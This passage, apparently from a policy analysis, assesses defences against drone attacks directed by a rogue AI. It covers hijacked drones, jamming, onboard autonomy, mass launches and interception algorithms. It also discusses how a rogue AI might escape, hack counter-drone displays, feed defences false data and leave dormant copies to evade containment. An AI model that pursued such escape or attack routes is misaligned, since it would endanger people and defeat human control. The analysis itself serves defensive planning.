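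Police most often stop a drone by finding its operator and having them land it, which would fail if an AI had hijacked the drone. If the drone broadcast Remote ID, officers might trace it to its registered owner or last take-off point, but the owner could be unaware of the hijacking and unable to land it. Officers would then have to rely on technical tools such as protocol takeover or jamming, which should work as long as the hijacker is sending commands over the ordinary link. The Boston Marathon takeover is evidence that officers can take control of a drone at a real event. If the hijacker had altered the drone's software so that it no longer needed commands, officers would be dealing with an autonomous drone.

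A power plant would probably have no certified officer to try any of these defences, but the consequences would usually be modest. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) states that one small drone often has limited ability to do large-scale damage to hardened infrastructure. The same drone could halt flights at an airport just by being there.

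#### Several drones steered over a data link

In this case, a large AI model on a distant computer directs a handful of drones, which send it pictures or positions. Defenders can detect this link and attack it. A broadband jammer can affect every drone within range that uses the frequencies it covers, so defenders do not have to deal with the drones one by one. Several drones entering closed airspace together would also look much less like a mistake than a single drone would, which should make the officer's judgement easier.

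Jamming would cut the drones off from the model, but a drone that already had a fixed destination might keep flying towards it. Stopping these drones is the weak step, because defenders would have to intercept each one separately.

A town's police might also hesitate to use a jammer while the FCC's ruling is in dispute. A clear legal answer on jamming would therefore help more in this attack than in the others.

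#### One drone with onboard autonomy

Existing defences against an attack by a rogue AI are weakest at crowded places. A drone that needs neither a radio link nor satellite navigation gives defenders less warning, and they can stop it only by force. The safest way to do that above a crowd is with a tethered net, which is still unproven against fast drones.

Falling debris would matter little over a remote substation, but hardly any substation has an interceptor or anyone allowed to launch one. A concrete shelter would protect the transformer inside it, and Ukraine's results give much stronger evidence for shelters than any test so far has given for nets.

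AI direction would change little for the defenders at the site, since a human attacker could send the same drone.

#### A large launch at many sites

Countries at peace lack the regional defences that stopped most drones in the Gulf and Ukraine. Even the thousand officers the FBI plans to have could staff only about 200 posts around the clock, so if several hundred American sites were attacked, most would be undefended. Widening legal powers in the week of the attack would not supply the missing crews.

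The national decision could be harder than the local ones. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which people played senior US officials advising the president. The exercise began with a massive cyberattack by an unknown culprit. About a week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and controlled robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

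The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed, some of them incompatible. Retaliating against China, for example, makes no sense if China did not attack. A government needs to know who sent the drones to decide how to prevent the next wave, even though an officer with 90 seconds to protect a stadium does not. Many players also thought that a rogue AI that widespread might be nearly impossible to counter. They wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised machines, and said the United States had not done the work to make one.

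The players ran into the same problems in separate runs of the exercise, which is good evidence of gaps in planning. The exercise provides no evidence about how likely the attack is, and its designers almost guaranteed that the players would find the AI hard to contain by choosing a scenario in which it had already spread everywhere.

An attack on this scale also has a weakness that smaller ones lack. Somebody has to put the drones in place, and every purchase, delivery and helper could alert the police. If each of these steps has the same independent chance of being noticed, the attacker's chance of keeping the plan secret is:

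chance of staying secret = (1 − chance of being noticed at each step)ⁿ, where n is the number of steps

If each step of a plan has a 2 per cent chance of being noticed, a plan with ten steps stays secret about 82 per cent of the time, and one with 100 steps about 13 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration. Steps that resemble ordinary business would be less noticeable, and a rogue AI that hijacked a whole drone fleet would need far fewer steps.

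### Attacks on the defence itself

A counter-drone system is also a computer network, in which radars, receivers and cameras send data to command software and officers act on what the software displays. A rogue AI skilled at hacking might try to make that display unreliable or shut it down instead of outflying the interceptors. This is an inference from what AI agents have done to other companies' systems. There is no public evidence that anyone breached the World Cup's counter-drone network.

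On June 12, 2026, the day after the World Cup opened, CBS News' *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones, threatens World Cup, monitor says* reported that Handala, a hacker group linked to Iran, had threatened the tournament and claimed to have hacked the FBI's FPV drones. Handala said it had seen "every image and every suspect" the drones had captured for months. The SITE Intelligence Group, which had found Handala's statement, disputed the evidence. The Times of Israel's *Iran-linked group claims hack of FBI drones, threatens World Cup* (2026) reported that one video of the supposed hack was a software company's promotional video from December 2024, showing how an American police department surveyed tornado damage.

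The story grew as others repeated it. El Imparcial's *Un grupo hacker proiraní afirmó haber tomado el control de los drones* (2026) reported that the group claimed to have taken control of the drones, and that the US agency called the claims completely false. CSIS described the same claim as a breach of the FBI's "counter-drone feeds", although Handala had been talking about pictures from camera drones. The episode is not evidence that American counter-drone sensors are easy to hack, but it suggests that an attacker could use an easier tactic, which is to make officers doubt a working system by telling a believable lie.

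Sharing data improves the defence but also increases this risk, because one fault in a shared live map like Kansas City's could mislead every agency that relies on it.

The usual precautions against hacking should help, but the most useful precaution may be to have a sensor and a crew that can work without the network. An officer with a separate camera can check whether a drone on the screen is there. Players in RAND's game asked for secure communications and backup systems for the same reason. A site that lost its shared map could still defend itself, though less well.

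### What AI adds to the defence

When several drones arrive, defenders have to decide which interceptor should chase which drone, and revise the plan as the radar picture changes. Computers do this faster than people. Pandey and Muniraj, at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, designed a program to do it.

The program first scores each attacker. A drone scores higher if it will reach the protected zone sooner, if it matters more to the links between the attacking drones, or if its likely path looks more dangerous. The score accounts for uncertainty in the sensor readings. The program then pairs interceptors with attackers across the whole group and repeats the calculation at regular intervals. It limits how often an interceptor can change targets, because one that keeps switching may never catch anything.

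Pandey and Muniraj simulated six interceptors against ten attacking drones, with at least 5,000 runs for each kind of sensing. The interception rate was 99.9 per cent with perfect sensing and 85.6 per cent when the sensors sometimes missed drones or misjudged their positions. These rates appear to be shares of the attacking drones, which would mean that with imperfect sensing an average of about 1.4 of the ten reached the protected zone.

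The drones and the zone were the same in both settings, so most of the loss presumably came from poorer information. That is a strong argument for buying better sensors before more interceptors. But even the lower figure rests on assumptions that favour the defence. The simulated interceptors could fly at least three and a half times as fast as the attackers. To have that advantage over an FPV drone at 160 km/h, a real interceptor would have to reach 560 km/h. The simulation also assumed that the links between the command centre and the interceptors were completely secure, but a rogue AI might attack those links.

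The paper also derives an upper limit on how long the defenders should need, on average, to deal with all the attackers. When there are more attackers than interceptors, it is:

expected time ≤ time to first detection + (A − D) ÷ (E × D) + (1 + ln D) ÷ E

This example assumes that the lowest chance of an attempted capture succeeding, multiplied by the share of possible attempts that the defenders actually make, is 0.5. Six interceptors would then need at most about seven rounds of planning after detection to capture ten attackers, and at most about 24 rounds to capture 60.

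Most of the extra time comes from the formula's middle term, which grows with the number of attackers per interceptor. The formula does not guarantee that the defenders will finish before a drone arrives. Good software can therefore make a small defence more effective, but enough drones can still saturate it.

Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, guarded a moving ground vehicle with three small quadcopters that needed no command link. The quadcopters had no satellite navigation and did not communicate with one another. When a fourth drone approached, they surrounded it, and when it came within a metre of the vehicle, they closed in on the intruder as if to collide with it.

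The method worked with real drones, which is more convincing than a simulation, and a defence without radio links would be harder to hack or jam in flight. However, the flights were in a laboratory, where a motion-tracking system supplied the positions that onboard sensors would have to measure outdoors. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.36 metres a second, slower than walking pace, and there was only one attacker. The defenders closed in about 39 seconds after surrounding it, partly because they were waiting for it to become a threat. They would have less time against an FPV drone. The researchers left attacks by several drones to future work.

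In the near term, AI may be more useful in the earlier steps. It can compare radar tracks with known flights and point cameras at any that don't match, which would save the officer time without giving a computer control of a weapon. Such software needs independent testing, since one radar's machine-learning classifier did badly in DHS's trials.

### Controls that act before launch

The surest way to stop a drone attack is to prevent the launch. In June 2026 the FBI broke up the alleged plot against the White House martial arts event before anyone flew a drone there (ABC News, *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology*, 2026). Such police work would be less useful against a rogue AI that needed no human helpers, or whose helpers did not know they were aiding an attack.

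Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose that governments track advanced AI chips, developers guard their models against theft, and AI companies block dangerous requests. They intend these controls mainly to keep AI away from terrorists, but the first two could also make it harder for a large model to escape and run somewhere unnoticed. They would have much less effect on small programs, since a drone's onboard computer needs no advanced chip.

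Gruetzemacher suggests requiring autonomous machines to have cryptographic approval that their hardware checks, so that changing a machine's software would not be enough to take it over. This could work well against hijacked fleets if people kept the approval keys out of the AI's reach. It would not stop older drones or drones built from parts. Regulators could begin with large commercial fleets, where one break-in might affect many aircraft and a single company could add this check to all of them.

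If a rogue AI were already active, Gruetzemacher proposes that governments respond in stages. They would first isolate individual systems, then shut down groups of computers, restrict networks and recall autonomous machines. As a last resort, they would cut the power the AI depends on. Cutting power across a country would cause the kind of blackout the government was trying to prevent, and Gruetzemacher warns that the harm could reach billions of people.

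In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines extreme measures against an AI that had spread around the world. They include shutting down the internet and setting off an electromagnetic pulse high above the Earth, which could damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer also considers specialised AI tools for fighting the rogue system. According to Gruetzemacher, Vermeer thinks a complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult and is unsure whether one of the proposed AI tools could compete with a rogue AI.

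None of these measures would protect a stadium from a drone already flying toward it with its instructions on board. Containment would help against the next attack, but a rogue AI might leave dormant copies of itself to restart once people restored the networks.

Generous and colleagues ask for more modest preparations. They want scientists to study rogue AI on computers cut off from other networks, and teams and equipment to be ready before an emergency. They also want defenders to publish less about how they detect malicious AI, since models learn from public text. The research, teams and equipment would cost little compared with a nationwide interceptor network. Publishing less, however, would prevent independent researchers from checking whether the defences work.

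*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* makes a good general argument for protecting infrastructure directly. Safeguards that could stop a rogue AI from doing harm should also work when a hostile state or terrorist group directs the AI, so nobody would have to know in advance which threat was coming. The main objection, as the title acknowledges, is that hardening is difficult, and the post discusses RAND's hope of building such safeguards rather than a system that already has them.

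### How much the defender's own limits cost

Defenders would have to obey the law and avoid endangering bystanders and other aircraft, constraints that a rogue AI could ignore. These constraints could decide the outcome of an attack on a full stadium. They would matter far less at a power plant with no radar, interceptors or defence crew, which could do little to stop an attack even without them.

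The American requirement that a certified officer personally give the command causes only a minor delay against one drone. But if the officer took five seconds to check and approve each interception, ten approvals would take 50 seconds. In the most favourable case from DHS's radar tests, defenders have 51 seconds to stop an FPV drone after identifying it, so the approvals alone would use almost all of that time. If one command could cover the whole group, most of the delay would disappear.

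*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* discusses the same problem on a larger scale. It suggests that people relying only on AI systems that follow simple instructions might lose to a rogue AI acting at superhuman speed. But it also raises the possibility that winning would mean handing more and more power to other AI systems, even though the aim is to protect human control.

At a single site, an officer could decide in advance to let interceptors act on their own during an attack, within a small area that aviation authorities have already closed. It would be sensible to start with net-carrying interceptors over empty ground, where a mistake would probably mean losing only a drone. The officer would still switch the system on and could switch it off. The American rule, as it now seems to read, would have to change to allow this.

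The argument against automating defences much further is that they can make mistakes too quickly for people to intervene. Kuwait's air defences shot down three friendly American fighters during a war in which people were supposed to be checking. A rogue AI might also feed the defence false information to provoke such a mistake, and a system that fired without human approval would then shoot down the wrong aircraft for the attacker. Over cities and near airports, requiring a person to approve each shot is therefore worth some delay, at least until independent trials show how often automatic systems fire at the wrong aircraft.
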